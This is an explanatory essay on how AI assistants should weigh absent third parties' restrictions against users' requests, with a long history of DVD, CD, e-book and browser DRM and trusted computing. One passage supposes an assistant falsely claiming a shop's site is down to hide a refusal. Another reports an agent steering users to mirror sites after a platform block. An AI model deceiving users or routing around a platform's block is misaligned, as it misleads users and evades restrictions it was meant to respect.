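# How AI assistants should weigh absent third parties' interests against the user's requests

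## The question and the parties to it

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks for its user. Many of those tasks affect someone outside the conversation, for example a songwriter, the operator of a website with rules for its visitors, or the maker of a machine the user has bought. These absent third parties take no part in the exchange and usually never learn of it. But they may have restricted what the user can do, and the question is when the assistant should enforce those restrictions. The question is older than AI assistants, because disc players, e-book readers and personal computers have all enforced outsiders' rules against the people who owned them.

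### Three requests

A user asks an assistant for the full lyrics of a song that came out last year. The absent third party is whoever owns the copyright in the words, normally a music publisher together with the songwriters. The provider is the company that trains and runs the model, OpenAI in the case of ChatGPT. There may also be a developer, a business that builds its own product on the provider's model and can give the model instructions. If the user typed the same request into a karaoke app that ran on an OpenAI model, the app's maker would be the developer, and the user might not know that OpenAI was involved.

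Another user asks an AI agent to order a pair of boots from an online shop. An AI agent is an assistant that can take actions, such as browsing or buying, as well as answer questions. The shop is the absent third party, and its terms forbid AI agents. Real companies disagree about whether to allow them. Goswami (2026) reports in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* that in September 2026 Amazon banned Muse, Meta's personal agent, while the e-commerce company Shopify welcomed it. Morton (2026) writes in *Depop Adds AI Agent Restrictions, Arbitration & Class Action Waiver* that Depop, a marketplace for second-hand clothes, has added restrictions on AI agents to its US terms that take effect on 1 January 2027. On a marketplace, the third parties' interests may also conflict, since the platform may want to keep the agent out while the person selling the boots would welcome the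 sale.

The last request comes from a farmer whose tractor has stopped at harvest because a sensor failed. The farmer buys and fits a new sensor, but the tractor's software will not run normally until a dealer's technician approves the part with the manufacturer's program. The technician cannot come for days, so the farmer asks an assistant for help getting past the lock. The manufacturer is the absent third party, and so, to a lesser extent, is the dealer, who would lose a fee. Unlike the song and the shop in the other requests, the tractor belongs to the person asking for help.

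### Who can instruct the assistant

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, ranks the sources from which a model may take instructions. OpenAI's own firm rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Other text, such as a web page the model has opened or a passage the user has quoted, has no authority unless someone higher in the ranking grants it some. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the ranking had stayed fundamentally the same.

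So the publisher, the shop and the tractor maker cannot tell the assistant what to do. If the shop's home page has a line ordering AI agents to leave, the assistant should treat that line as information. It is good evidence that a restriction exists, and the assistant may have reason to respect the restriction, but the shop's order is not itself a reason.

Under this scheme, OpenAI still wants its models to consider the plausible preferences of third parties when interpreting an instruction. The October 2026 version lists care as one of five values, and care includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A model can consider third parties' interests without obeying them, and most of the hard cases concern how much weight to give those interests.

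OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a reason not to let the model decide for itself whose demands should prevail. If OpenAI trained its models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on a very wide range of moral questions. This argument supports a fixed list of people who can give instructions, but it doesn't settle how much an assistant should do, unprompted, for people who are not on the list.

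A company's role depends on the conversation. If the boot shop builds its own shopping assistant on an OpenAI model, the shop is the developer, and the assistant should follow its instructions, including instructions to steer customers towards the shop's own products. When a customer shops there using another company's agent, the shop is a third party and has no such control. This may partly explain why a retailer would welcome AI shopping in general but still want to keep other companies' agents out.

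### Four grounds for a restriction

A third party may base its restriction on a legal right, a contract term the user accepted, a technical lock, or only a wish.

A legal right binds people who never agreed to it. In the lyrics request the right is copyright, which lets the owner of the lyrics forbid others to copy them, within limits. The main limit in the United States is fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took and the effect on the market for the original. A critic who quotes two lines of a song in a review has a good case for fair use, but a website that posts the full lyrics next to advertisements does not. No fixed number of words separates fair use from infringement, and only a court can give a binding answer, after the copying has happened. An assistant often does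 not know why the user wants the lyrics, so it cannot apply the test with much confidence, even if it knows the law well.

A contract term binds only those who accepted it. A platform's terms of service are a contract with its users, who usually accept them by ticking a box when they open an account. Few read them. eBay's User Agreement, for example, sets the conditions "under which eBay offers you access". Breaking a term is ordinarily a breach of contract, not a crime. eBay also reserves the right to limit or suspend users who it believes are violating the agreement. The boot shop's term therefore binds the buyer if the buyer has an account there. Whether it also binds the company that runs the agent is less clear, since that company may never have agreed to it.

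A technical lock is a measure that stops the act, such as encryption on a disc, a login page, or the check in the tractor's software. A company can install one even if it has no right or agreement that a court would enforce, although in the United States a separate law forbids getting past certain locks.

The remaining case is a third party who has only a wish, with no legal right behind it. The standard example on the web is robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the automated visitors that should stay away. The file does not block anything, so a program can read it and visit the site anyway. A wish can still be a reason to hold back. Most people would not repeat a story that a friend wanted kept private, even though no contract binds them. But a wish is a weaker reason than a legal right, and its weight probably depends a good deal on whose wish it is and why they hold it.

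eBay's dealings with AI agents show how loosely these grounds hang together. The company's agreement had already forbidden robots and "other automated means" in general terms. In autumn 2025 it added "buy for me" agents to its robots.txt file, as EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision* recounts. In January 2026 it announced new wording for the agreement itself. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* gives the old and new clauses, and the new one names "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) along with any process that tries to place an order without human review.

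Some agents kept using the site anyway. Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*, describes a person who had used Muse for several weeks to compile a daily digest of watches on sale at eBay, with prices and shipping details, until the agent reported in November that the site had blocked it. Muse wasn't buying anything, but the clause covers automated access "for any purpose", so on its wording the digest had been a breach from the first day. The technical block was new in November, and it worked unevenly at first. OpenAI's bots have eBay's permission, according to Shopifreaks' *eBay bans unapproved agentic shopping bots from its platform* (2026), so whether a task breaches the clause can depend on which company's agent does it.

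One ground can also apply without another, as when a lock blocks a lawful act. Anyone may copy the text of a nineteenth-century novel whose copyright has expired, but a bookseller can still sell it as a file that the reader's software will not copy. The farmer's position is similar, since fitting a new sensor to one's own tractor is generally lawful, but the lock still stops the tractor.

A term, for its part, can forbid what no statute forbids. Event tickets are a special case, because a US law of 2016 bars software that gets round the limits on how many a person may buy. For boots there is no American statute requiring the customer to press the order button in person. (Whether the statutes on unauthorised computer access apply once a shop has told an agent to stay out is a contested point, and Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over it.)

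Copyright can also protect a work that anyone can read for free. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an essay about the first version of the document, makes this point about song lyrics, which are typically free to read online. Its author found the full lyrics of the *Ghostbusters* theme in five seconds. When a newspaper article is behind a paywall, the publisher both holds the copyright and restricts access.

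### What the assistant can do

An assistant that notices a restriction has more options than complying or refusing. Below are six of them, as they would apply to the three requests.

| Response | Song lyrics | Order at the shop | Tractor lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | Print the full words | Place the order | Explain how to get past the lock |
| Help with a warning | Print them and mention the copyright | Place the order after telling the user that the shop may close the account | Explain, and mention the warranty and the law on locks |
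| Offer another route | Summarise the song and name a licensed lyrics site | Find the boots and leave the user to place the order | Look for an authorised repairer who can come sooner |
| Decline | Tell the user that it will not print the words | Tell the user that it will not order from this shop | Tell the farmer that it will not help with the lock |
| Block | Delete lyrics that the user has pasted into a document | Stop the user's browser from opening the shop's checkout | Disable the farmer's own diagnostic program |
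| Report | Notify the publisher | Tell the shop which customer tried to use an agent | Tell the manufacturer which farmer asked |

A single request can involve several of these parties. In one example OpenAI uses to illustrate its rules, a user asks a library assistant for the complete text of a story about four clever bunnies. The assistant declines to print it and offers a summary, a list of characters or a discussion of the themes.

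An assistant that declines a request withholds its own help but leaves the user free to act. Enforcing a restriction goes much further, because the assistant acts to hold the user to it by blocking, reporting or monitoring (keeping watch on the user for the outsider's benefit). The difference is clear when the user is compared with someone who has no assistant. After a refusal, the person who wanted lyrics can still search for them, the buyer can still order the boots by hand, and the farmer can still ring a mechanic, so they lose only a little time. A block or a report leaves them worse off than if they had never opened the program, because it removes something they could otherwise have done or exposes them to a penalty.

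Mistakes also do more harm when an assistant enforces an outsider's restrictions than when it only declines to help, and they are easy to make because the assistant usually sees only one conversation. It may not know that the person asking for lyrics wrote the song, or that the shop has given this customer permission. A user who is wrongly refused can explain or go elsewhere, but one who is wrongly reported may lose an account, and may find out only afterwards that there was anything to explain. The outsider does not depend on the assistant for protection, since a publisher can sue and a platform can suspend an account. In court the user can respond, for instance by pleading fair use, but they can't do so when a machine enforces the restriction on the spot.

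Reporting users to third parties would also affect what users tell an assistant. The farmer described the broken tractor to get help with it. If the assistant passed that description to the manufacturer, it would be using the farmer's own words against the farmer, and other farmers would soon learn to say less. OpenAI rules out this role for its models, which must not act as "an enforcer of laws or morality". The company itself, however, monitors for violations of its usage policies and, after human review, may refer cases to the police if they involve imminent serious physical harm or other severe risks to public safety.

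The distinction is not always clear. A refusal leaves the user free only if it is honest. If an assistant decided not to place an order but told the buyer that the shop's website was down, it would keep the buyer from trying by hand, which comes close to blocking. Offering another route can blur the distinction in the opposite direction. Apetrei notes that after eBay blocked Muse, the agent sometimes sent users to outside sites that mirrored eBay's listings. This helped someone looking for a watch, but from eBay's side it looked more like a way round the block.

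The question is hardest when the user has no alternative to the assistant. Declining a request is mild only as long as the user has other ways to do the task. If every provider trained its models to decline the same request, or if a manufacturer made its own assistant the only way to access a tractor's settings, a refusal would block the farmer as completely as if the assistant had locked the machine.

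## Copy protection on DVDs, CDs, e-books and browsers

Film studios began selling films on DVD in 1997, after some hesitation. Unlike a videotape, a DVD could be copied any number of times without loss of quality, so the studios wanted players that would show a film without letting the owner copy it. They adopted an encryption system called the Content Scramble System (CSS), whose history is unusually well documented because courts in two countries examined it.

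### How the player served the studio

CSS encrypts the film, and a player needs the right keys (strings of digits) to show it. The Oslo first instance court's *Jon Johansen Court Decision* (2003) describes three kinds of key. A title key encrypts the film, and a disc key encrypts the title key. The disc also carries the disc key, but only encrypted with a selection of about 400 player keys. Each licensed player contains at least one of these.

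When the owner presses play, the disc drive and the player first authenticate each other. The player then uses its player key to unlock the disc key, the disc key to unlock the title key, and the title key to unlock the film. If one maker's key leaked, the licensor could leave that key off future discs, and other makers' players would still work.

A maker had to accept the licensor's conditions to get a player key. It had to keep the key secret, build the player so that the owner could not extract it, and not add a digital output useful for copying. In 2000 the fee was one million yen, about $9,200, for each category of product, with no royalty, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Shawn C. Reimerdes*.

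The secrecy was a bigger obstacle than the fee for people who used Linux, a free operating system. Linux programmers usually publish their source code so that others can inspect and improve it, which would reveal any secret key in the program. In the autumn of 1999, Linux had no DVD player. The DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), which came to run the licensing, states in its *Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* that Linux manufacturers are welcome to apply, and it names one that holds a licence. Licensing helped companies willing to keep their code closed, but not volunteers who published theirs.

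CSS was weak encryption. US export law had limited the keys to 40 bits, and design flaws reduced the real protection to about 16 bits, as the Norwegian appeal judges Skjæggestad, Stavang and colleagues (2003) found in *The Norwegian DVD case*. They also noted that commercial pirates with special equipment could copy a disc with its encryption intact. Such a copy would play on an ordinary player. So CSS did little to stop a factory from making pirate discs, but it gave the studios control over who could build a player and what that player would do.

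They used this control for purposes unrelated to copying. The licence divided the world into regions, and players had to refuse discs from other regions. A Norwegian who bought a film on holiday in New York could not watch it at home. Region coding is technically separate from CSS, according to *Post-Hearing Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2003), a filing by an American digital-rights group. The licence joined the two by requiring makers of computer players to build the region check into the same part of the program as the decryption. Owners of newer computer drives could change the region five times, after which the last choice was permanent.

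DVD CCA defends region codes on the ground that films open in cinemas at different times. A film that opens in America in December may not reach Tokyo until months later, when the American disc is ready. Without region codes, DVD CCA argues, everyone would have to wait for the disc until the film had finished its run everywhere. This is reasonable for a film's first year or so, but the code on a disc never expires. The codes also allowed studios to charge different prices in different regions. Skjæggestad and colleagues put the price of American discs at about half that of European ones, and mention Norwegian shops that had sold customers discs their players could not play.

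Studios could also mark part of a disc so that the player ignored the skip button. They used this for copyright notices, and some used it for advertisements. Buyers had not agreed to any of these conditions, because the licence was a confidential contract between the licensor and the makers.

### DeCSS and the Norwegian courts

In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, began working on a way to play DVDs without a licensed player, together with people he knew only by their online names. One of them, "the nomad", had reverse-engineered a software player made by Xing, which had left its keys almost unprotected. Johansen combined the nomad's decryption code with another programmer's authentication code, added a simple interface, and published the program as DeCSS on 6 October. It saved an unencrypted copy of a film to the computer's hard disk. The user could then play the film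 on any machine or copy it like any other file.

The studios' trade association and DVD CCA complained to the Norwegian police. Prosecutors charged Johansen under a law against breaking into other people's data and asked for a 90-day suspended sentence. The Oslo first instance court acquitted him in January 2003. It held that guilt under the law depended on whether a person was entitled to the data, and that someone who has bought a film is entitled to watch it, even in a way the producer did not expect.

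The appeal court agreed in December and went further. Skjæggestad and colleagues held that a buyer could make a private copy of a DVD, partly because discs scratch easily. The studios had printed a ban on copying on many covers, in small type and often in English. The judges held that a seller could not use a one-sided notice to take away what copyright law allowed, and they quoted an expert committee that had likened such notices to "private lawmaking". They also declined to punish Johansen for what others might do with the program, because it had a lawful use. The prosecutors decided not to appeal, as the digital-rights network EDRi reported in *Norway* (2004). Norway adopted its own ban on circumventing copy protection in 2005.

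### Section 1201 and the American courts

The United States already had such a ban in section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998. The section forbids two kinds of conduct. One is circumvention itself. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* states that no person may "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a work".

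A separate part of the section forbids supplying devices, software or services for circumvention. The ban applies to a tool if its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if someone markets it for circumvention. The ban also covers supplying tools that defeat locks that allow access but prevent copying. The section does not ban using such a tool, because ordinary copyright law already governs the copying.

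The section leaves fair use intact as a defence to copyright infringement but does not make it a defence to circumventing copy protection. A film teacher who wants two scenes for a lecture may be entitled to show them and still break the law by getting them off the disc. Congress knew of this problem and wrote exceptions for purposes such as encryption research and making programs work together. It also let the Librarian of Congress grant others every three years.

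The studios used the ban on supply against Eric Corley, who ran the hacker magazine *2600* and had put DeCSS on its website. Judge Lewis Kaplan heard the case in New York in 2000. Corley's lawyers argued that CSS was too weak to "effectively control" access to anything. Kaplan answered that the law would then protect only unbreakable locks, which need no protection. The lawyers also argued that Johansen had written DeCSS to help create a Linux player. Kaplan did not believe that this was his only purpose, and held that his purpose did not affect whether Corley had supplied an illegal tool. (The Norwegian appeal judges later accepted Johansen's account.) On fair use, Kaplan agreed that CSS could make some lawful uses difficult or impossible, but found that Congress had deliberately given them no defence. He ordered Corley not to post DeCSS or knowingly link to it.

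Corley appealed and lost. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit accepted that computer code can be speech, but held that Congress could regulate what the code does when a computer runs it. The judges compared DeCSS to a skeleton key with a slogan on it. They also rejected the argument that a buyer who has the studio's permission to view a film may therefore decrypt it, because the statute requires permission to decrypt, which the studios had given only to licensed makers of DVD players. Fair use, they said, did not entitle anyone to a copy in the best available format, and a critic could still record the screen with a camcorder.

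The Norwegian and American courts differed mainly on what the buyer had bought. In Norway, the purchase gave Johansen a right to the film, and he could choose how to watch it. The United States had a newer and stricter statute, under which the studio still controlled how buyers could watch the film after it sold them the disc. The American rule makes the restrictions enforced by the player much more powerful, because an owner who disagrees with them may not lawfully bypass them, even for a use that copyright law permits.

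The exemptions have softened this only a little. The Librarian exempted two classes of works in 2000, according to the Federal Register (2003). In 2003 EFF asked for four more and got none. They would have let people play copy-protected CDs that malfunctioned, watch foreign DVDs on American players, skip advertisements on discs and make full use of films whose copyright had expired. Six exemptions were in force by 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, and later rounds added some for repair. Each exemption must be renewed every three years. It also lifts only the ban on getting past the lock, so a person who has one may find that nobody can lawfully sell them the means to do it.

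### Sony BMG's hidden software

DVD players came with restrictions built in, but in 2005 Sony BMG, one of the four largest record companies, added restrictions to computers that people already owned. It sold music CDs that installed a program called XCP on a Windows computer when the owner inserted the disc and accepted a licence agreement. XCP limited the buyer to three copies of the disc and made it hard to move the songs to an iPod, the most popular music player of the time.

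XCP hid itself with a rootkit to stop people from removing it. A rootkit makes files and running programs invisible to the computer's owner, and attackers normally use one to keep control of machines they have broken into. The licence agreement did not mention the rootkit. The music player on the disc also contacted a Sony BMG server and identified the album.

Mark Russinovich, a Windows specialist, found the rootkit on his own computer and published his discovery on 31 October 2005. XCP hid any file whose name began with a certain prefix, and within two weeks attackers had released malicious software that used the same prefix to hide. Deleting XCP by hand could disable the CD drive, and Sony BMG's first removal tool opened another serious security hole. By then the company had shipped about 4.7 million discs with XCP, covering 52 albums, and sold about 2.1 million of them. Dan Kaminsky,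 a security researcher, found signs of XCP on more than half a million networks.

Sony BMG recalled the discs in November and later gave buyers replacements and downloads to settle their lawsuits. In 2007 it agreed with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to pay up to $150 to people whose computers the software had damaged.

Section 1201 made the episode worse. Alex Halderman, a graduate student at Princeton, had found problems with the discs before Russinovich published, but he waited several weeks to disclose them while lawyers advised on whether his research was legal. One of the six exemptions of 2006 addressed this by allowing people to test and repair security flaws created by CD copy protection.

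XCP did not need to be malicious to do this damage. It was meant to restrict the computer's owner, so it had to work against the owner to function at all, and a program that can hide from the owner can hide other things too. The owner had also clicked to accept it, which is some evidence that such consent can mean little.

### Amazon and the Orwell e-books

In July 2009, after a complaint from the rights holder, Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* from the Kindle e-readers of people who had bought them. It also stopped selling the editions and refunded the price, which was 99 cents in some cases. MobileReference, the company that had offered the editions on Amazon's store, did not hold the American rights. Both books were out of copyright in some countries, such as Australia, but *Nineteen Eighty-Four* remains protected in the United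 States until 2044.

The rights holder had a good claim, better than the studios' claim to keep a Norwegian from watching an American disc. The copies were infringing, and Amazon was entitled to stop selling them. But the buyers had done nothing wrong. When a bookshop discovers it has sold pirated paperbacks, it or its supplier pays damages, and it does not enter its customers' houses to take the books back. Justin Gawronski, a high-school student in Michigan, had been annotating *Nineteen Eighty-Four* for a class, and after Amazon deleted his copy, his notes no longer referred to any text.

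Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, apologised within days and called the company's solution "stupid". Amazon later offered to restore the books with their notes or pay $30. Gawronski sued, and Amazon settled for $150,000. It also promised not to delete books from American customers' Kindles unless the customer agrees, the payment fails, a court or regulator orders it, or Amazon is protecting the device from malicious software.

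This promise limited when Amazon would remove books from readers' devices, but the company kept the ability to do so. A court could therefore order it to remove a book from every device, an order nobody could have carried out against printed copies.

### The vote on DRM in browsers

By the 2010s people were watching films in web browsers. A browser is the traditional example of a user agent, software that acts for the person using it, and that person can inspect and change most of what it does on a page. Film companies did not want to send their films to such a program. They had relied on plug-ins, mainly Adobe's Flash and Microsoft's Silverlight, which users installed separately and which had a long record of security flaws.

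Encrypted Media Extensions, or EME, replaced the plug-ins with a standard connection between a web page and a decryption module in the browser. The page passes a request from the module to the film company's licence server. If the server allows playback, it sends back a key that only the module can read, which keeps the key hidden from the user and the rest of the browser. The module then decrypts the film. Google, Microsoft and Apple make the main modules and keep their workings secret. EME resembles CSS, except that the server can allow or refuse playback each time someone presses play.

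The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, debated EME for years. Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor and the W3C's director, approved it in July 2017. He argued that film companies would use DRM whether or not the W3C approved EME, and that if browsers could not show their films, people would watch them in separate apps that could learn more about the user. A browser can at least confine the decryption module so that it has little access to the rest of the machine. The Sony BMG affair supports this argument, because XCP did its harm by running without such confinement.

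EFF, a W3C member, objected mainly to the effect of section 1201. Once a browser contained an access control, a company could threaten people who got past it for lawful reasons, such as a researcher looking for security flaws or a programmer adding descriptions for blind viewers. As a compromise, EFF proposed that members could adopt EME if they promised to use the anti-circumvention laws only against people who had also broken some other law. Members could still have sued for copyright infringement. The W3C did not adopt the proposal, and EFF appealed against the director's decision, the first such appeal in the organisation's history. In the vote that followed, 108 members supported EME, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. The W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day.

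The proposal was a good test of what the standard's supporters wanted. A company that only wanted to prevent infringement would have given up little by accepting it, although some members may have feared that pirates would pose as researchers. EFF was also right to worry about new browsers. In 2019, Google kept Samuel Maddock waiting for four months, then refused to supply its module for the open-source browser he was building for watching videos with friends. Linux programmers had the same problem with DVDs twenty years earlier.

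### What owners lost and whether infringement fell

Rights holders can fairly reply that these systems made new offers possible. A studio can rent out a film for a few dollars because the copy stops working after a day or two. A streaming service can offer thousands of films for a monthly fee because subscribers can't keep them. If they could keep everything they opened, a month's subscription would have to cost about as much as a film library. People who rent a film have not lost the right to keep it, because they never paid for that right. DVD CCA similarly claims that the studios would not have released their films on DVD without protection.

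That claim was probably true in 1996, but the studios did not withdraw when the protection failed. DVD CCA now counts more than 80,000 titles with CSS, most of which must have appeared after DeCSS. The law may partly explain this, because a ban on circumvention tools still kept copying out of ordinary products even though the protection was weak. The company Kaleidescape sold a home system that stored permanent copies of its customers' DVDs. In 2012 a California court ruled that this breached the CSS licence, and DVD CCA announced a settlement in 2014.

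The rental argument is also weaker for things people buy. DVD owners couldn't freely choose a player or play foreign discs, and Kindle owners lost a book. Sony BMG's customers lost control of their computers over an album that would have been sold on an ordinary CD a few years earlier. None of these restrictions was needed to offer cheap rentals. EME viewers have lost less, since most are renting, but they can watch only in a browser whose maker has obtained a module.

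It is hard to show that infringement fell. The best evidence that CSS had some effect is what happened after it was broken. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York noted that advertisements for decrypted films first appeared online in substantial numbers in late 1999, after Johansen published DeCSS. But the studios conceded that they had no direct evidence of anyone using DeCSS to copy a film and then sending it over the internet. The Norwegian judges thought such copying was impractical at the time, because an uncompressed film would have taken about 12 days to transfer over a typical digital telephone line. Kaplan, who considered compressed files and university networks, found that a transfer could take between three minutes and six hours. Faster connections soon made his estimate more relevant, and film piracy grew.

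XCP was even less likely to work, because it ran only on Windows and one unprotected copy is enough to supply a file-sharing network. Between 2007 and 2009, the record companies dropped DRM from the downloads they sold. Because they did so at different times, Laurina Zhang, who studies business strategy, was able to measure the effect. She found that digital sales rose by about 10 per cent overall and by about 30 per cent for albums that had sold less well, with no gain for the most popular ones. Zhang measured sales, not infringement, but a large rise in piracy would probably have reduced sales.

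Streaming is harder to judge, because DRM arrived together with low prices and convenience, either of which could have drawn people away from piracy. Unlicensed copies of new series still tend to appear online within hours of release. Of the four episodes, only Amazon's deletion certainly removed infringing copies, and the people who lost them had bought them in good faith.

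## Trusted computing: machines that prove to outsiders what they will do

DeCSS worked because any program with the right key could decrypt a DVD, even without the studios' approval. From 1999 an alliance of computer companies worked on a stronger kind of control called trusted computing, which lets a computer prove to an outsider which programs it is running. A film company can then check the player before sending the film, and a bank can check a customer's software before opening the account.

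### Recording, sealing and reporting

The proof comes from a small security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which most new PCs contain. The chip stores secret keys that no program can read. It also has several registers, each holding one number.

When the computer starts, each program takes a hash of the next one before running it. A hash is a short string of digits that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated hash. The chip then updates a register:

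new value = hash(old value ‖ hash of the program)

The symbol ‖ means that the chip joins the two numbers end to end. Suppose the computer starts its firmware, then the operating system, then a video player, with hashes *f*, *s* and *p*. The register begins at 0. It becomes *a* = hash(0 ‖ *f*), then *b* = hash(*a* ‖ *s*), and finally *c* = hash(*b* ‖ *p*). So *c* depends on every program and on the order in which they started. A program can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so malicious software can't erase the record of its own start. Only a restart returns the register to 0. (Nothing checks the first piece of firmware, so everyone has to trust whoever made it.)

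The chip does not judge the programs or stop them from running. David Safford, an IBM researcher who had tested one of the early chips, wrote in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002) that it "doesn't execute anything".

The chip can also seal data, which means encrypting it so that the chip will release it only when the register holds a particular value. If a virus has altered the operating system, the value is different and the data stays locked. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, seals the disk's key, so a thief who starts a stolen laptop from another operating system can't read the files. Ordinary updates change the value too. *A Trusted Open Platform*, by England, Lampson and other Microsoft engineers, suggested that the old version of the operating system could reseal the data for the new version before handing over to it.

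In remote attestation, the chip reports its register value to an outsider. The outsider sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the register value, using a key that the owner cannot extract and that the manufacturer can vouch for. The outsider checks the signature and compares the value with a list of those it accepts. The owner cannot send a false report, though they can refuse to send one.

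### A film and an altered player

Suppose a family rents a film online. The player requests it, the rental server sends a random number, and the family's computer returns a signed report. The server finds that the report matches firmware, an operating system and a player that the film company has approved. It then sends the film encrypted, with a key that the chip releases only while the computer stays in that state. The hardware also stops other programs from reading the player's memory, since the owner could otherwise copy the decrypted film from there.

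Now the owner alters the player to show larger subtitles. The new version runs well, but its hash is different, so the register ends at a different value and the server won't send the next film. Editing the report would invalidate its signature, and sending an old report would fail because it contains the wrong random number. The film the family has already downloaded won't open either, because the chip won't release the key. To watch it, the owner has to put the old player back and restart.

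The server can't distinguish a player altered to enlarge the subtitles from one altered to copy the film, since a hash shows only that the file has changed. The company could examine the altered player and add it to the list, but it has little reason to spend money doing so for one customer.

### The dispute over Palladium

In June 2002 Microsoft announced plans to build this into Windows under the code name Palladium, later renamed the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base. A small second operating system would run beside Windows and protect any program that used its services. The chip came from the industry alliance, which became the Trusted Computing Group in 2003 and included Intel, IBM, HP and Microsoft.

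Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, objected that the chip would hold keys its owner could not see. He called the plan "treacherous computing" in *Can You Trust Your Computer?*. In one of his examples, a boss emails staff telling them to shred the company's audit documents. An employee could forward the email to a reporter, but if the company had protected it, the reporter's computer would not open it.

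Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, worried more about competition. A law firm that wanted to stop using Microsoft Office in 2003 had to install another program, train its staff and convert its files. In *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003) imagined the same firm five years later, holding protected documents from perhaps a thousand clients. To open them in a rival program, the firm would need a digital certificate from each client. Anderson also predicted that courts would order companies to delete books from people's machines. Amazon's removal of Orwell's novels in 2009 showed that the danger was real, although Amazon had no court order and did not need a security chip.

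The designers replied that the critics had misdescribed the technology. Safford noted that Anderson, in the first version of his FAQ, had described the chip as taking control of the computer at start-up and checking a list of banned serial numbers, and that the specification included neither function. Safford also took the chip's weak protection against physical attack by its owner as evidence that its designers had not meant it for DRM, which he personally considered "stupid". Microsoft (2003) denied in a technical FAQ that Palladium could delete unlicensed software or stop Linux from running.

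Many of these corrections were fair, and Anderson's revised FAQ describes the chip as passive. But they did not address the main objection, that a chip does not need to block a program if servers refuse to deal with anyone who runs it. Microsoft explained in its FAQ that DRM systems keep enforcing the rules a user has accepted even if the machine's owner later tries to get around them. It also wrote that owners would be in complete control of their machines, apparently meaning that they could choose whether to use the system. Anderson replied that an owner who turned it off would lose the keys to protected files, and perhaps access to a bank account. Seth Schoen of EFF thought Microsoft's sense of control was very narrow. Schoen (2004) observed in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles* that, by that standard, people control a computer if they can switch it on and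 off.

The designers also acknowledged a weakness that matters for copyright. England and colleagues expected some people to break the protection on their own machines, and warned film distributors to assume that those people could pass on unprotected copies. As with Sony BMG's discs, one such copy would defeat the protection. By contrast, a software company that wants to keep its customers from switching loses little if a few experts break the protection and switch. So attestation was probably better suited to locking in customers than to preventing infringement, which supports Anderson's emphasis on competition.

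The Trusted Computing Group responded to its critics by publishing principles that called it inappropriate to coerce people into using the chip, but the principles were only guidance. A review published by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2005) praised the group for admitting conflicts it could not resolve, but criticised it for having no way to punish companies that ignored the principles. A draft of the principles had accepted coercion where a business needed it to survive, and gave banks as the example. Schoen pointed out that banks were surviving without attestation, and that most firms describe their controversial decisions as necessary.

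### The owner override

A year earlier, Schoen (2003) had proposed a technical remedy in *Trusted Computing*, which welcomed sealing and protected memory and objected only to the way attestation worked. Outsiders had never been able to tell for certain what software a computer was running, and Schoen thought this had been good for owners. Some banks at the time claimed to require Microsoft's browser, for example, but customers with another browser could still use the bank's website by setting their browser to identify itself as Microsoft's, which reliable attestation would have prevented.

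The proposed owner override would let a computer's owner have the chip sign a report describing whatever software the owner chose. The owner would have to be sitting at the machine, so a virus could not use the override. A bank would therefore still learn of changes made without a customer's knowledge, but the customer could keep deliberate changes private. The family in the film example could alter the player, report the original one and watch the film. An employer could still check its staff's computers, because it owns them and would control the override.

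In *Difference between TCPA-Hardware and a smart card* (2003), David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley, distinguished a machine's reports to its owner from its reports to strangers. A company checking its own servers for tampering can hold the signing keys, since it has no reason to deceive itself. Only a report meant to convince strangers needs a key that the owner can't know. Wagner concluded that reports to strangers caused nearly all the trouble.

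But some strangers have good reasons to want a reliable report. In an online game, altered software may let a player see through walls, so honest players often want the game to check everyone's computer. Schoen accepted that the override would let cheats pass this check. It would also hurt research projects that spread a large calculation over volunteers' computers, because a volunteer could send back invented results. Two companies might agree to read each other's trade secrets only on machines that prevent copying, and the override would let either break the agreement unnoticed.

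For companies in that position, Schoen suggested making each report slow to verify. A firm could still check a few of its partner's machines with little computing, but a service would need too much to check millions of customers. This would not help online games, because they also have millions of players to check.

Schoen found a more serious flaw at the end of 2003. The override was supposed to leave banks able to detect a virus, but Schoen (2003), replying to Wagner on a cryptography mailing list, described an attack that defeats this:

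1. A criminal alters the browser on a customer's computer so that it connects to the criminal's machine, which in turn connects to the bank.
2. The bank asks for a report, and the customer's chip produces an honest one that shows the tampering.
3. The criminal discards this report and uses the override on the other machine to sign a report of clean software.
4. The bank sees a valid signature from a genuine chip and lets the criminal in.

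The bank could prevent this by recording in advance which chip each customer has. An employer can do that easily for its own laptops, but a bank would have extra work with every new customer and computer. Fraudsters could also talk people into using the override, and Schoen doubted that any design could both give owners full control and protect them from such fraud.

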